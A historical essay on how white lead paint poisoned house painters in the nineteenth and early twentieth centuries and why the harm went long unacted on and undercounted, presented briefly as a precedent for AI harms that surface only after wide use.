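# White lead and house painters: a precedent for AI harms found only after wide use

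## What was white lead, and how did it poison house painters?

White lead (*céruse* in French) is basic lead carbonate, a heavy white powder that painters ground into linseed oil to make paint. The pigment is ancient, and throughout the nineteenth century it poisoned house painters. Physicians described the illness in detail while the trade continued, and most countries did not restrict the pigment until the twentieth century. France passed its law against lead paint in 1909. Judith Rainhorn's *Blanc de plomb. Histoire d'un poison légal* (2019), which Magda Fahrni reviewed in 2023, describes this long delay as a kind of collective accommodation, in which a society knows of a danger and tolerates it.

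AI systems already in use include chatbots on general release and programs that public agencies run to flag suspicious benefit claims. Some harms from such systems have come to light only when many people were already using them. White lead is a well-documented earlier case of a product that injured people through ordinary use while it stayed on the market. The comparison needs care, because white lead was already an old substance with a suspected danger when its use grew in the nineteenth century and more people began handling it for a living.

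### The pigment and its manufacture

White lead is a compound of two parts lead carbonate to one part lead hydroxide, 2PbCO₃·Pb(OH)₂. It bends light strongly and needs little oil to form a workable paste, so a thin coat hides whatever lies beneath, a quality painters called "body". The fullest English account of the pigment and its effects is Legge and Goadby (1912), *Lead poisoning and lead absorption*. Thomas Legge was the medical inspector of factories at the Home Office, and Kenneth Goadby was a pathologist who served as surgeon to white lead works in east London. They estimated that three coats of white lead could match four of zinc white, the less toxic substitute, unless the painter was skilled with zinc. Fewer coats meant less labour. White lead was also affordable and lasted well outdoors, particularly on window sills and under cornices where water collects.

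The method of making white lead hardly changed in two thousand years. Pliny described makers corroding lead in earthen pots of vinegar sunk in a heap of dung. The vinegar supplied acid vapour, and the rotting dung supplied warmth and carbon dioxide. The later "Dutch process" used the same arrangement on the scale of a building. Workmen spread spent tanning bark on the floor of a brick chamber some 25 feet high, set out pots of dilute acetic acid, laid strips of lead in or on the pots and covered them with boards. They stacked up to ten or fifteen of these layers and left them for 80 to 100 days. As the bark fermented, the temperature rose to between 75 and 80°C. The acid turned the surface of the lead into lead acetate, and the carbon dioxide turned the acetate into white lead.

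Men then went in to collect the white crust by hand. They crushed it off the remaining metal, ground it in water, dried it in stoves and packed it in barrels. Several of these steps filled the air with powder, and emptying the stacks and stoves released the most.

Large-scale production of white lead in France began early in the nineteenth century, on the outskirts of Paris and in the north, above all at Lille. It was painted on the inside and outside walls of buildings and on ships. Rainhorn describes the French workforce as male, but Chevallier, who surveyed manufacturers and doctors, reports in *On the Causes of Colica Pictonum* (1836) that women also worked in the trade, as did children of fourteen and fifteen. Exposure extended well beyond the factories to the building trades. House painters were the second-largest group, after white lead makers, among the lead poisoning cases that the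 physician Tanquerel des Planches gathered at a Paris hospital in the 1830s.

### What a painter did with it

A painter began a job by mixing his paint. If the white lead came dry, he stirred the powder into oil, and some of it rose into his face. The particles were on average less than a thousandth of a millimetre across, small enough to stay in the air. Goadby used a beam of light to watch white lead dust settle alongside dust from a coarser lead compound that potters used. The white lead was still in the air fifteen minutes after the other dust had cleared. Painters who bought their pigment already ground in oil avoided this part of the danger.

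Brushing the paint on was probably the stage with the least risk of lead poisoning. Goadby tested the common belief that fresh paint gave off lead vapour by putting newly painted boards into animals' cages every day. The animals sickened whether the paint contained white lead, lead sulphate or zinc oxide, which suggested that lead was not the cause. He then passed warmed air over the pigment pastes and into other cages for three months, and those animals stayed well. Chemical analysis found no lead in what came off the white lead paste. Turpentine, which painters used as a thinner, made an animal ill very quickly by itself and damaged the kidneys of those exposed to it.

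That result casts doubt on some older reports. An 1840 review of Tanquerel's *Treatise on the Diseases Occasioned by Lead* repeats the case of a Dr Corsin, who slept for two nights in a newly painted room near Paris, developed colic, then fits and delirium, and died. Tanquerel attributed the death to lead. If Goadby was right about vapour, either something else contributed or the painters had left dust behind.

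The most dangerous step in painting was dry rubbing down. To get a smooth finish, a painter sandpapered each dry coat before applying the next, and he also rubbed down old paint before covering it. This turned the hard lead paint back into powder at about the height of his mouth. Mackenzie (1927), in *Lead Paint (Protection Against Poisoning) Act, 1926. Report*, the record of a Home Office inquiry, explained why painters did not wet the surface first. They could use wet pumice stone to take off old paint, but a fine finish seemed to require sandpaper, and ordinary sandpaper wore through as soon as it became damp. In coach painting, where the method was much the same, water also raised the grain of the bare wood under the first coats, and sandpapering could take up a third of a man's time. Later rules on painting therefore singled out dry rubbing down.

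Painters often burned off old paint that was too thick to rub down, and breathed some of the fumes. Paint also dried on their overalls and flaked away as dust whenever they moved or brushed themselves down. Painters could also swallow paint when they ate. A physician writing in *Diseases of House Painters* (1869) complained of men who hurried to their meals with paint on their hands and wore clothes saturated with it. Legge and Goadby reported the post-mortem of a sign-painter who had worked for only a few days before the illness reached his brain. Three weeks after he stopped work, paint was still thick under his fingernails.

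### Why dust mattered most

For much of the century, the usual advice to painters was to wash. *Lead Colic* (1870) held that the poison came mainly from particles on food, and that a workman could win "total exemption" by trimming his nails, washing before meals and drinking milk. The theory was reasonable, because lead poisoning causes violent pain in the gut, as something swallowed might. Some early hints contradicted it. One of Chevallier's informants thought that women in white lead works fell ill less often because they did not do the powdering, and the 1840 reviewer judged inhaled dust to be the most frequent cause of colic.

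Legge and Goadby had better evidence that the danger came mainly from breathing dust. Men who rolled metallic lead got it all over their hands and often ate without washing, yet they suffered less than white lead workers, who took special precautions but breathed dust. In 1906, one white lead factory tore out floors full of old powder. It had 18 cases of lead poisoning that year, compared with 9 the year before and 4 the year after. Sixteen of the 18 were among workers in the dusty processes.

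The French writer Meillère objected that the nose and throat catch dust before it can reach the lungs, so people swallow most of what they inhale. Goadby tested this by drawing air laden with white lead through a series of water-filled bottles and eight feet of wet rubber tubing. Lead still came out at the far end, and a damp throat was unlikely to trap more of the dust than the apparatus had.

Goadby also compared animals that breathed lead dust with animals that ate lead. The breathing group fell ill sooner, though the air they inhaled held at most a tenth of the lead that the others received in food. He estimated that only a tenth of the inhaled lead reached the lungs, and so concluded that lead was about a hundred times more dangerous when inhaled. That figure is rough because the fraction reaching the lungs was an estimate, but inhaled lead was more dangerous even without that assumption.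 Swallowed lead was also harmful, especially to animals that also received alcohol.

For house painters in particular, Legge and Goadby put the causes in this order:

1. dust from sandpapering one coat before applying another
2. dust from mixing dry white lead with oil
3. dust from paint that had dried on overalls
4. food handled with unwashed hands
5. fumes from burning off old paint

They considered dirty hands a more important danger in painting than in any other lead trade. But scrubbing before every meal addressed only the fourth danger on the list, and a painter who sandpapered all afternoon was still exposed to the first.

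### The illness

Lead poisoning, which older writers call plumbism or saturnism, usually caused warning signs before it disabled anyone. The face turned pale and then pinched as the fat beneath the skin wasted. A man who had always been punctual might start to oversleep. Many lead workers had a blue-grey line along the gums, which Legge and Goadby took only as proof of exposure. Of 1,217 colic patients Tanquerel saw, 1,195 had shown at least one warning sign beforehand.

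The pallor came partly from anaemia, because lead destroys red blood cells. Haemoglobin, the pigment that carries oxygen in the blood, could fall to about a third of its normal level in men who were still doing heavy work.

Painters most often went to a doctor for colic. The pain came in spasms low in the abdomen, generally after days of constipation, and sufferers screamed and rolled on the floor. Pressing hard on the belly relieved the pain, which helped doctors tell colic from other conditions. The pulse often dropped to 40 or 50 beats a minute. Attacks could recur for weeks after a man had left work, and one patient had them for eight weeks.

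Lead poisoning next affected the nerves and muscles. In wrist-drop, the muscles that lift the hand stop working and it hangs from the forearm, a disastrous injury for a painter. One of Legge and Goadby's patients first noticed that he could not straighten his little fingers, and within forty-eight hours he could not lift either wrist. He recovered fully with treatment, but persistent paralysis wasted the muscles and left the hand clawed.

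The most serious acute form of lead poisoning was encephalopathy, or damage to the brain, which caused delirium, convulsions or coma. It sometimes followed a long, worsening headache and sometimes came without warning. Some patients who survived an attack had no memory of it.

Kidney disease was the last effect to appear, and it developed with few obvious signs. Doctors then called the chronic form Bright's disease, and Legge and Goadby regarded it as an established late result of lead poisoning. They cited official mortality figures for 1900 to 1902, adjusted for age, in which Bright's disease caused 74 deaths among painters and plumbers for every 35 among men in general. The whole difference cannot be attributed to lead, because the figures combine two trades and Goadby's animal experiments suggest that turpentine may have caused some of the damage.

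This order is typical, but many patients did not follow it. Heavy exposure to dust over a short period tended to cause colic, or encephalopathy in severe cases, while smaller amounts over many years more often led to paralysis and failing kidneys. The slow, severe form was common among house painters.

Latency, the time between exposure to a cause and the appearance of harm, varied widely with lead. At Clichy and Courbevoie, two white lead works outside Paris, men had their first colic after an average of 51 and 57 days, respectively. In two patients whom Legge and Goadby followed, the extensor muscles of the wrist were weak for eight and eleven months before they failed. Kidney disease took longer still. On British death certificates that mentioned lead, workers who died of encephalopathy were on average 32 years old, and those who died of Bright's disease were 43.

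The body stores some lead and excretes some, and a painter could keep working for years as long as the two roughly balanced. A dustier job, another illness or a bout of heavy drinking could upset the balance and bring on an attack of lead poisoning, which might then look as if the drinking had caused it. A painter who fell ill after ten years had probably worked on many houses and could hardly tell which of them had poisoned him.

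### Three delays

Latency helps explain why people can miss a harm, but not why they don't act on one they know about. To make sense of the history of white lead, we have to distinguish three delays.

The delay in recognising a harm is the time between the first injuries and competent observers identifying their cause. For lead, that delay ended early. Legge and Goadby credit a physician named Stockhusen with tracing the colic of miners and smelters to the fumes of molten lead in 1656. By the 1830s, "painter's colic" was an ordinary medical term.

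The harm can't be measured until someone records cases systematically and knows how many people were at risk. From 1895, Britain required doctors to report lead poisoning, but only if the patient had contracted it in a factory or workshop, and most house painting was done elsewhere. Latency also makes cases harder to count, because a death from kidney disease long after the exposure is easily attributed to something other than lead.

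The delay in acting is the time between recognizing the harm and reducing exposure through a rule or a change in the product. A government that is sure of the cause can act before all the cases are counted, but it can also have excellent figures and still do nothing. *Should the Use of White Lead as a Paint Be Forbidden by Public Authority?* reported in 1853 that a French doctor had already advised his government to forbid the pigment on public buildings. The French ban came in 1909, fifty-six years after that report.

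## How much did doctors know, and when?

Doctors knew that white lead made painters ill before anyone produced it on an industrial scale. Rainhorn stressed this order in an interview with the French medical magazine Décision & Stratégie Santé. She is plainly right about colic, the most common complaint. Doctors learned of some other effects much later, a few only in the late twentieth century.

### Before Tanquerel

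The 1840 review of Tanquerel's *Treatise on the Diseases Occasioned by Lead* credits Nicander, a Greek writer of the second century BC, as the first to describe the colic and the paralysis and trace them to lead. Later physicians mostly lost the connection and named outbreaks of colic after the places where they occurred, such as Poitou, Devon and Madrid. François Citois described the Poitou colic in 1616 and, according to Winder's *The History Of Lead* (1994), blamed unripe grapes.

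In 1700 the Italian physician Bernardino Ramazzini included a chapter on painters in his book on the diseases of workers. He listed palsy, blackened teeth and a sickly complexion among their complaints, and blamed the materials they handled. These included white lead, cinnabar, varnish and oil, and he did not separate the effects of white lead from those of the others.

The cause of the colic became clear in the mid-eighteenth century. *Louis Tanquerel des Planches (1810-1862) and the history of discovering lead poisoning* (Walusinski, 2021) credits Théodore Tronchin with being the first to formally identify it, in 1757. Tronchin held that people got the colic by breathing lead vapour or swallowing lead, particularly in drinks kept in lead vessels. Ten years later, Sir George Baker showed that Devon cider contained lead and that cider from other areas did not. Devon makers lined their presses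 with lead, and when they stopped, the colic disappeared.

In 1761, François-de-Paule Combalusier published a book on the colic "of Poitou or of painters", which treated the two as one disease. Benjamin Franklin, in a passage that HistoryNet quotes, observed that the illness struck tradesmen who used lead "however different their trades", and he included white lead makers and painters in his list. But in 1762 a Norman doctor named Bonté argued for a separate "vegetable colic" caused by tart drinks. By the end of the century, doctors had realised that drink makers were adding lead oxide to those drinks to take away the bitterness.

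François Victor Mérat's 1812 treatise, expanded from a thesis he defended in 1803, filled 300 pages and described more than a hundred cases. Walusinski concludes from this treatise and Combalusier's book that doctors by then fully understood lead colic and its cause. But Mérat gave only a few lines to convulsions, paralysis and delirium, which he thought rare and not very important. He also believed that copper could cause the same colic. A French doctor who had read Mérat could recognise a painter's colic and its cause, but probably would not have known that lead could affect the brain without causing colic first.

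### Tanquerel's patients

In 1831, while still a student, Louis Tanquerel des Planches began examining patients with lead poisoning at La Charité, a Paris hospital long known for treating painters' colic. His 1834 thesis described paralysis from lead, based on twelve cases. He kept collecting cases, and in 1839 he published a two-volume treatise of more than 1,100 pages.

It covered 1,217 cases of colic. The reviewer reproduced his list of occupations for 1,213 of them, all but nine of whom had come to La Charité over eight or nine years, and added the other forms of lead disease for comparison:

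| Trade | Colic | Pains in the limbs | Paralysis | Loss of sensation | Encephalopathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White lead makers | 406 | 220 | 31 | 9 | 25 |
| House painters | 305 | 168 | 22 | 6 | 20 |
| Red lead makers | 63 | 104 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| All trades | 1,213 | 752 | 101 | 23 | 72 |

The columns overlap because one patient could have several of these conditions. More than 500 of the colic patients also had pains in their limbs. The remaining trades included potters, type-founders, colour grinders, and people who made glazed cards by coating pasteboard with a hot paste of white lead. About four-fifths of the 24 workers who made one kind of card got colic.

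The 72 cases of encephalopathy were the most original part of the work. Tanquerel, who had coined the word in 1836, sorted the cases by their main symptom. Eighteen patients had delirium, 6 had coma, 14 had convulsions and 34 had a mixture. The delirium could be quiet, with the patient staring and losing track of his answers, or so violent that he tore his clothes and attacked people on the ward. Hospitals sent some delirious patients to the Bicêtre asylum, which kept them for months after they had recovered in case they relapsed.

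Ten of the 72 had worked with lead for a month or less, and one had worked with it for 52 years. Six had never had any other lead illness. Tanquerel inferred that encephalopathy was a separate disease, not a late stage of colic as earlier writers had tended to assume. A painter who had never had colic therefore could not assume he was safe.

Sixteen of the 72 patients died. The treatments of the time may have made the illness worse. Tanquerel left 34 patients without active treatment and only one died, whereas four of the six who received opium died. Doctors may have kept opium for the most alarming cases, so the comparison proves little about the drug. It suggests, though, that in 1839 doctors could identify the cause of the illness much more reliably than they could cure it.

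### Why the evidence was strong

Tanquerel had no control group of similar people who had not been exposed to lead. A researcher today would want one, to check that the illness was not equally common among them. Several other kinds of evidence made up for the lack of a control group.

Tanquerel's patients came from dozens of trades that had little in common except lead. Mérat had listed 17 colic patients from copper trades, which seemed to contradict the view that lead was the only cause. Tanquerel examined similar cases and found that copper workers got colic only from tasks that used a little lead. He also noted that none of more than fifty patients with mercury tremors had become paralysed.

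The council responsible for public health in Paris had asked him to propose preventive measures, so he also visited workshops and questioned owners, foremen and workers. He found that illness was most common where lead was a powder, and much less common where men handled it solid or wet. In one incident that came close to being an experiment, several boys at a royal factory in the Rue des Prouvaires spent a day unrolling sheets of lead in a small room full of dust. By the next day, all but one had colic.

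Tanquerel gave the most weight to relapses. Patients recovered away from lead and fell ill again when they went back to it, which he considered irrefutable proof. Doctors now use similar reasoning to decide whether a drug caused a side effect. They stop the drug, see whether the symptom fades, and note whether it returns if the patient takes the drug again. Comparing each patient's health with and without exposure partly substitutes for a control group.

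A man who went back to the workshop also went back to long hours and drink, so a sceptic could blame those instead of lead. Tanquerel thought that drinking brought on attacks, and he saw more patients arrive on Tuesdays and Wednesdays, after heavy drinking on Mondays. But in 1836 he published a case in which the lead came from doctors, not the workshop. They had given a former painter lead acetate for heart failure. His old colic came back, paralysis spread from his arms to his legs, and he died.

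Illness in animals was another reason to doubt that drink was to blame. Cats that spent time in the white lead and red lead workshops walked in circles, had convulsions and died quickly, and rats there lost the use of their hind legs. In his own experiments, Tanquerel put lead acetate under the skin of rabbits but could not reproduce the disease. To show that lead did not enter through intact skin, he rubbed lead compounds into a dog and a rabbit and applied lead plasters to another dog, and all three stayed well. The reviewer called these trials "superficial and trivial", because none had lasted more than twelve days and people often worked with lead for months before falling ill.

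The last piece of evidence was a chemical analysis of the brains of two patients who had died of encephalopathy. Alphonse Devergie, a physician, and Gaston Guibourt, a pharmacist, did the analysis for Tanquerel and found lead in both brains. They dried the tissue, burnt it to charcoal, heated the charcoal in a porcelain crucible and dissolved what remained in hydrochloric acid. Hydrogen sulphide then produced a dark precipitate if lead or copper was present, and a blowpipe could recover the lead as metal.

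Finding lead in a body was not enough by itself, because chemists had already found traces of it in ordinary bodies. Devergie got stronger evidence from a colour grinder who had worked for eighteen months and suffered three earlier attacks of colic. The man's brain, muscles, blood and other organs contained seven or eight times as much lead as those of people who had died of unrelated diseases. This was a comparison with unexposed people, though on a very small scale.

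Factories that had reduced the dust also provided evidence. The reviewer cited a works at Portobello in Scotland that crushed its white lead under water or damp, kept its floors wet and made the men wash before meals. Colic disappeared there for several years, then returned to a limited extent when the rules on cleanliness slackened. A manufacturer at Pézenas, in the south of France, told Chevallier that he had changed his process so that nobody had to powder the pigment, and that he had seen no case for nine years. These accounts agree with the hospital cases but carry less weight, because owners had an interest in reporting good results.

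Tanquerel still could not explain how lead did its damage. He thought colic was a neuralgia, or nerve pain, of the gut, a theory for which the reviewer saw no support, and he admitted that he did not know how lead acted on the spinal cord. This did not weaken the case that lead was the cause, because the illness was distinctive, often followed exposure within weeks, and usually eased when exposure stopped. A careful doctor can establish the cause of such an illness from individual patients. Kidney disease had none of these features, and doctors were slower to connect it with lead.

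### What the study could not show

Hospital cases are a poor measure of risk without the number of people exposed. Tanquerel roughly estimated that number by asking masters, foremen and workmen and consulting police registers. He put the number of house painters in Paris at 5,000 or 6,000. His hospital cases included 35 to 40 painters with colic a year, or about 1 in 150. The white lead works employed 106 people and produced 45 to 50 cases a year, nearly one for every two workers. Painting was therefore much less dangerous than making the pigment, but there were so many painters that they accounted for a quarter of all the colic.

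The figure of 1 in 150 is best read as a minimum, because it includes hardly anyone who went to another hospital and nobody who stayed at home or never saw a doctor. Tanquerel also estimated that nearly a quarter of those who painted for thirty or forty years had at least one attack. A rate of 1 in 150 a year would produce about that share, so this estimate may also be too low.

The factory figure of one in two probably overstates the risk to each man, because many took work in white lead only when their own trade was slack, and so far more than 106 probably worked there over a year. The hospital's clerks usually registered these men under their original trade, as masons, shoemakers or soldiers, so the registers often don't identify them as white lead workers. Tanquerel warned against relying on the registers alone.

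Doctors had understood the cause of lead colic for decades, but their estimates of the number of cases in Paris still differed by almost a factor of two. Jean-Louis Brachet, a physician, wrote in an 1850 treatise on the disease that the city's hospitals alone treated 500 to 600 victims a year, of whom 20 to 30 died. The hospitals' official returns for 1838 to 1847, which *Should the Use of White Lead as a Paint Be Forbidden* reproduced, average only 314 admissions and 11 deaths a year. The French doctor who presented the returns thought them too low, because lead illness took time to show itself and hospitals often recorded it as something else. He suggested at least 400 admissions and 15 deaths, and guessed that as many people again fell ill at home. Brachet's figure looks high for hospitals alone, but nobody can now establish the true number.

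### What Tanquerel proposed

Tanquerel wanted the government to enforce precautions that he described as "simple and inexpensive". In his thesis he had already suggested a legal limit on time spent in white lead workshops, such as one month in every three. The treatise added a long chapter on prevention. Among other measures, he recommended:

- constant ventilation
- face sponges and masks of his own design
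- oilcloth coats, and a changing room so that workers did not take dusty clothes home
- washing the mouth and teeth after work
- a ban on cooking and eating in the workshop
- a meal before starting, because he had noticed that fasting hastened the poisoning

He also opposed the custom of giving workers spirits as a protection against lead.

Tanquerel disagreed with many of his contemporaries about who was at fault for lead poisoning. In his 1836 survey, Chevallier traced most accidents to workmen's carelessness and advised manufacturers to dismiss those who kept drinking. Tanquerel, in his contribution to the same survey, said that everyone caught the disease because the factories took no precautions. Popular advice to painters later in the century followed Chevallier's view. *Diseases of House Painters*, for instance, complained in 1869 that men "persist in their work" after the warning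 signs appear.

Most of Tanquerel's general measures assumed a workshop, with an owner who could install a changing room and an inspector who could visit. A house painter worked in other people's buildings and moved on when the job was done. He could realistically have used only the mask, the coat and the advice about meals. The British editor who summarised Chevallier's survey saw another limit to what medicine could do. A doctor might urge a man with a family to leave the only trade he knew, but would know that another man, just as likely to fall ill, would take the job.

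Seventy years later, doctors were still using Tanquerel's figures. James (1909), in *A Case of Lead Encephalopathy*, described a girl of sixteen who coloured prints and sucked her brush to give it a point. After several months of poor health, she had convulsions and was unconscious for about two days. James compared her case with Tanquerel's 72 cases. The treatise had been available in English since 1848, and Winder thinks later investigators added little to its account of the symptoms.

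### What doctors recognised late

By 1839 at the latest, hospital doctors had identified lead as the cause of painters' colic, paralysis and encephalopathy, and had published their findings. Painters went on falling ill with all three for the rest of the century, and ignorance among doctors cannot explain it. The public may have known less about the scale of the harm. *Industrial Lead Poisoning* (1908) recalled that before 1895, when Britain made notification compulsory, the country had "only vaguely appreciated" how much damage industrial lead did. Some prominent French hygienists also drew attention away from the poison by blaming workers' illnesses on poverty.

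Kidney disease is a partial exception. In Tanquerel's post-mortems of colic patients, the kidneys mostly looked nearly normal, so he had little reason to suspect that lead harmed them. By 1869 *Diseases of House Painters* listed kidney disease beside colic and paralysis as an effect of paint, and by 1912 Legge and Goadby thought the link established. The link took time to recognize partly because the disease appeared long after exposure began, and partly because many people who never touched lead also developed Bright's disease. No single case could show that lead was responsible, and a painter's kidneys did not recover when he stopped painting. Doctors had to compare death rates between trades to see the connection.

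Doctors recognised harm at low doses later still. Lanphear, Vorhees and Bellinger (2005), in *Protecting Children from Environmental Toxins*, date the main research to the preceding three decades. Researchers in that period linked very small exposures to lower intelligence and behavioural problems, and found signs that each additional unit of lead did more harm at low levels than at high ones. Tanquerel could not have found this because he studied people ill enough to go to hospital, and a child who learns slightly more slowly than he otherwise would has no symptom that a doctor can see.

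The poisoning of children in painted homes is the clearest case of delayed recognition, although there had been hints. Tanquerel described small children who fell ill after sucking glazed cards. *The Earliest Appearance in the U.S. of an Experiment Showing Lead* (Ptak, 2019) quotes David Rosner and colleagues as saying that Tanquerel also mentioned children who developed colic after putting lead-painted toys in their mouths. Nobody seems to have asked whether the same paint on a wall or window sill might also harm children.

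In 1892 John Lockhart Gibson, Jefferis Turner and several colleagues reported lead poisoning among children in Brisbane, but they did not know where the lead came from. The record of the Queensland Parliament for December 1898 describes an official board that wrote to every doctor in the colony asking for cases of chronic lead poisoning and their supposed source. In 1904 Gibson, by then an eye specialist at the children's hospital, published a paper that traced the poisoning to painted railings and the painted walls of rooms. The LEAD Group, an Australian organisation, notes that this was twelve years after the first report.

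*Optic Neuritis Due to Lead Poisoning* (1909) explains how the children took in the lead. They held on to the railings of verandas and gardens while they played. After a year or two outdoors, the paint turned to powder that stuck to their fingers, especially in hot weather. Many of the worst affected were nail-biters. Some children developed a squint and swelling of the optic nerves. One boy of five became almost blind, and four years later he could count fingers only at two feet with one eye and at six inches with the other.

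Lead poisoning was difficult to diagnose in these children. They often had neither the blue line on the gums nor the wrist-drop that doctors looked for in painters, and doctors could easily mistake their stiff necks and headaches for meningitis. A urine test for lead could settle the question, but a doctor had to suspect lead before he would order one.

Rainhorn says that no nineteenth-century study warned of the danger of lead paint to the people living in a building, though two mentioned it in passing. Chevallier's survey noted in 1836 that white lead paint occasionally harmed the inhabitants of newly painted houses, and the 1840 review included the case of Dr Corsin. Both remarks were about fresh paint, but the greater risk to a household probably came years later, when the paint began to turn to dust. Rainhorn's statement seems to hold for old paint. Even in the French literature of around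 1900, she found only one exception, the chemist Jules-Louis Breton, who was behind the law banning lead paint and had experimented with a cat.

After 1904, ignorance explains less and less of the continued poisoning. Gibson campaigned for a ban, and Queensland's Health Act of 1922 prohibited lead paint in houses, according to the Encyclopedia of Australian Science. Yet in the 1960s, hospitals in the United States were still admitting thousands of children a year with lead encephalopathy, and Lanphear (2007), in *The Conquest of Lead Poisoning*, writes that about one in four of them died. In the 1980s, old paint caused an epidemic of lead poisoning in Paris. An enormous literature on lead paint existed by then, but according to Rainhorn, the authorities first blamed the families' cultural practices.

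## Why did painters' illness and deaths go uncounted?

In Britain, the duty to report lead poisoning applied only to factories and workshops, so house painters were almost entirely missing from the national figures until 1927. A wider law would still have missed many of them, because lead poisoning looked like several common ailments, painters worked in twos and threes for small firms, and the kidney disease that killed some of them also killed men who had never touched lead.

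### A law for factories and workshops

Notification is a legal duty to report each case of a disease to a public authority. Doctors already had this duty for infectious diseases when the Factory and Workshop Act of 1895 extended it to lead poisoning, and an Act of 1901 re-enacted the rule. According to Legge and Goadby, a doctor who believed that a patient had contracted lead poisoning in a factory or workshop had to inform the Chief Inspector of Factories at the Home Office. The owner had to send a separate notice to the local inspector and to the certifying surgeon, a doctor with official duties under the factory laws. The inspector and the surgeon then investigated whether the owner had broken any rules and whether the patient had been careless. The surgeon's report supplied the details for the national figures.

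From 1900 to 1909, the Home Office recorded 6,762 cases of lead poisoning, of which 275 were fatal. Legge and Goadby's main table sorts them by industry. White lead works had 1,295 cases and potteries had 1,065. Three rows cover men who used paint: coach-building (697), ship-building (269), and "paint used in other industries" (452). House painting has no row, so a man who sandpapered lead paint in someone's home could not appear in the table, though a man who did the same work on carriages in a workshop could.

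Factory inspectors heard of some house painters' cases anyway, although nobody had to report them. Hoffman (1927), in *Deaths from Lead Poisoning*, printed these figures beside the compulsory ones. Frederick Hoffman was the consulting statistician of the Prudential, an American insurance company. His tables show that in 1914 the inspectors learned of 35 deaths among British house painters, compared with 29 in all the notifiable trades together. The totals for 1914 to 1923 are as follows:

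| Group | Known cases | Known deaths | Deaths per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| House painters (no duty to report) | 653 | 186 | 28 |
| All notifiable trades | 2,899 | 226 | 8 |

Inspectors probably missed more of house painters' illnesses than of their deaths, which would explain why lead poisoning appeared three or four times as deadly for painters as for everyone else. According to Legge and Goadby, the Chief Inspector received a copy of every death certificate that mentioned lead poisoning. He would therefore usually learn of a painter's death if the doctor had named lead, but of a painter's illness only if someone chose to tell him.

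Figures for coach painters allow a rough estimate of how many cases he never heard about. Coach painters did similar work with similar paint, but their doctors had to report cases. Between 1900 and 1909, coach painters had about one death for every 17 cases. At the same ratio, the 186 deaths among house painters would imply about 3,200 cases instead of 653. The ratio for all notifiable trades in Hoffman's table gives about 2,400.

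These estimates may be too high, because house painters may really have been sicker. In his report for 1925, quoted in Mackenzie (1927), the Chief Inspector said that the known cases among house painters were twice as severe as those in factories, with four times as much chronic poisoning. Years of exposure could explain this, but so could mild cases seldom coming to his attention. He knew of 88 house painters with lead poisoning that year, and of 326 cases in all factories. Even without compulsory reports, he called house painting "easily first" among the occupations that caused the disease.

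The Lead Paint (Protection against Poisoning) Act of 1926 extended notification of lead poisoning to building painters. For reporting purposes, it treated a building where painters were at work as a factory. The Act took effect on 1 January 1927, more than thirty years after the first notification law.

Even then, the system for painters was weaker than the one for factories. A week before the Act took effect, a government order, *Lead Paint (Protection against Poisoning)* (Statutory Rules and Orders, 1926), excused the certifying surgeon from investigating the place where a poisoned painter had worked. The order gave no reason, but it was probably that painters had often finished the job and moved on by the time they fell ill, so the surgeon would have found only a freshly painted house.

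### An illness that looked like others

Doctors who had to report smallpox could usually recognise it, but lead poisoning was harder to identify because its symptoms included headache, anaemia, rheumatic pains and abdominal pain, all common in people who had never handled lead. Legge and Goadby admitted that there was "no precise standard" for what counted as lead poisoning. When doctors reported a case, they usually stated only that they believed the patient had it.

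In factories, a second doctor, the certifying surgeon, checked that belief. Over the ten years to 1909, the Home Office excluded 458 reports because the diagnosis was plainly wrong or the surgeon strongly disagreed with it. It kept another 424 but marked them as doubtful. The surgeons questioned about one report in eight, even though everyone involved knew the patients worked with lead.

Those checks removed false reports from the count, but no similar check added cases that doctors had missed. If a doctor mistook a man's lead poisoning for rheumatism, the doctor sent no notice and no surgeon reviewed the diagnosis. This probably happened more often to painters than to factory workers. Many lead factories had a surgeon who examined the workers regularly and knew the early signs of poisoning. A painter saw whichever doctor he could find, and might not think to mention that he had spent the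 previous month rubbing down old paint.

Alice Hamilton, an American physician who investigated industrial poisons, often had to discard a third of a hospital's lead poisoning cases because the young doctor on the ward had recorded the patient's trade only as "lead worker". That could mean a painter, a smelter or a man who made batteries. A painter recorded this way would be missing from a count of poisoned painters even though the hospital had diagnosed his lead poisoning.

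### Small firms and men who left

Potteries were relatively easy to monitor. Britain had about 550 of them, and Legge and Goadby could say how many cases of lead poisoning each had produced. Between 1904 and 1908, five potteries accounted for 75 of the industry's 517 cases and 377 reported none, so an inspector with these figures could tell which potteries to visit first.

Inspectors had no list of places to visit where house painters worked. Rhys Davies, a junior minister at the Home Office, told the House of Commons in June 1924 that house painters seldom worked more than two or three together and often moved from place to place. He said that regulating their work would take almost as many inspectors as painters (Hansard, 1924). He was arguing for a ban on lead paint indoors, so he had reason to exaggerate the difficulty of inspection, but the size of the trade supports him. At the end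 of 1926, the Home Office sent its draft rules on painting to nearly 36,000 people and organisations.

Small employers also saw very little of the disease. If one painter in a hundred fell ill each year, an employer with three painters would see one case every 33 years on average, and could honestly say he had hardly ever known lead to hurt anyone. At the same rate, a factory with 500 workers would have five cases a year, and its owner would almost certainly notice.

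Many people who used lead paint did not count as painters. Engineering employers told Mackenzie's inquiry that some firms used labourers and odd-job men, who had never served an apprenticeship as painters, to paint the firms' buildings. The employers wanted lighter rules for these men because they painted only occasionally. If one of them fell ill, the record might well describe him as a labourer.

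Other men gave up painting because of the lead. A man with wrist-drop could not do the work, and one whose colic kept returning had good reason to find another job. Nobody seems to have recorded how many left. Even in factories, the surgeon reported a case during the attack, and the Home Office heard no more about the man unless he went back to working with lead and fell ill again. If a former painter became a caretaker and died of kidney disease ten years later, his death certificate might list his occupation only as caretaker.

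When sick men leave a trade, the men who remain make it look healthier than it is. Epidemiologists call this the healthy worker effect. It was probably strong in painting because, as Legge and Goadby found, people differed greatly in how much lead they could tolerate. A sixty-year-old painter who had never been ill was good evidence that some men could tolerate lead, but observers could learn little from him about the men who had started alongside him and given up the trade.

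### Deaths recorded as kidney disease

Death records can reveal a harm that doctors did not name, because every death needs a certificate whether or not anyone suspected lead. The Registrar-General's office compared causes of death between trades for the years 1900 to 1902, and Legge and Goadby reproduced the results for trades with a high death rate from lead poisoning. The statisticians first adjusted for age, because a trade full of young men will have few deaths however dangerous it is. They then set the figure for all men at 1,000. A trade that scored 1,100 had a death rate 10 per cent higher than men in general would have had at the same ages. They also divided each score by cause of death:

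| Occupation | All causes | Lead poisoning | Bright's disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| All men | 1,000 | 1 | 35 |
| Painters and plumbers | 1,114 | 23 | 74 |
| File-makers | 1,700 | 56 | 134 |
| Lead workers | 1,408 | 102 | 160 |
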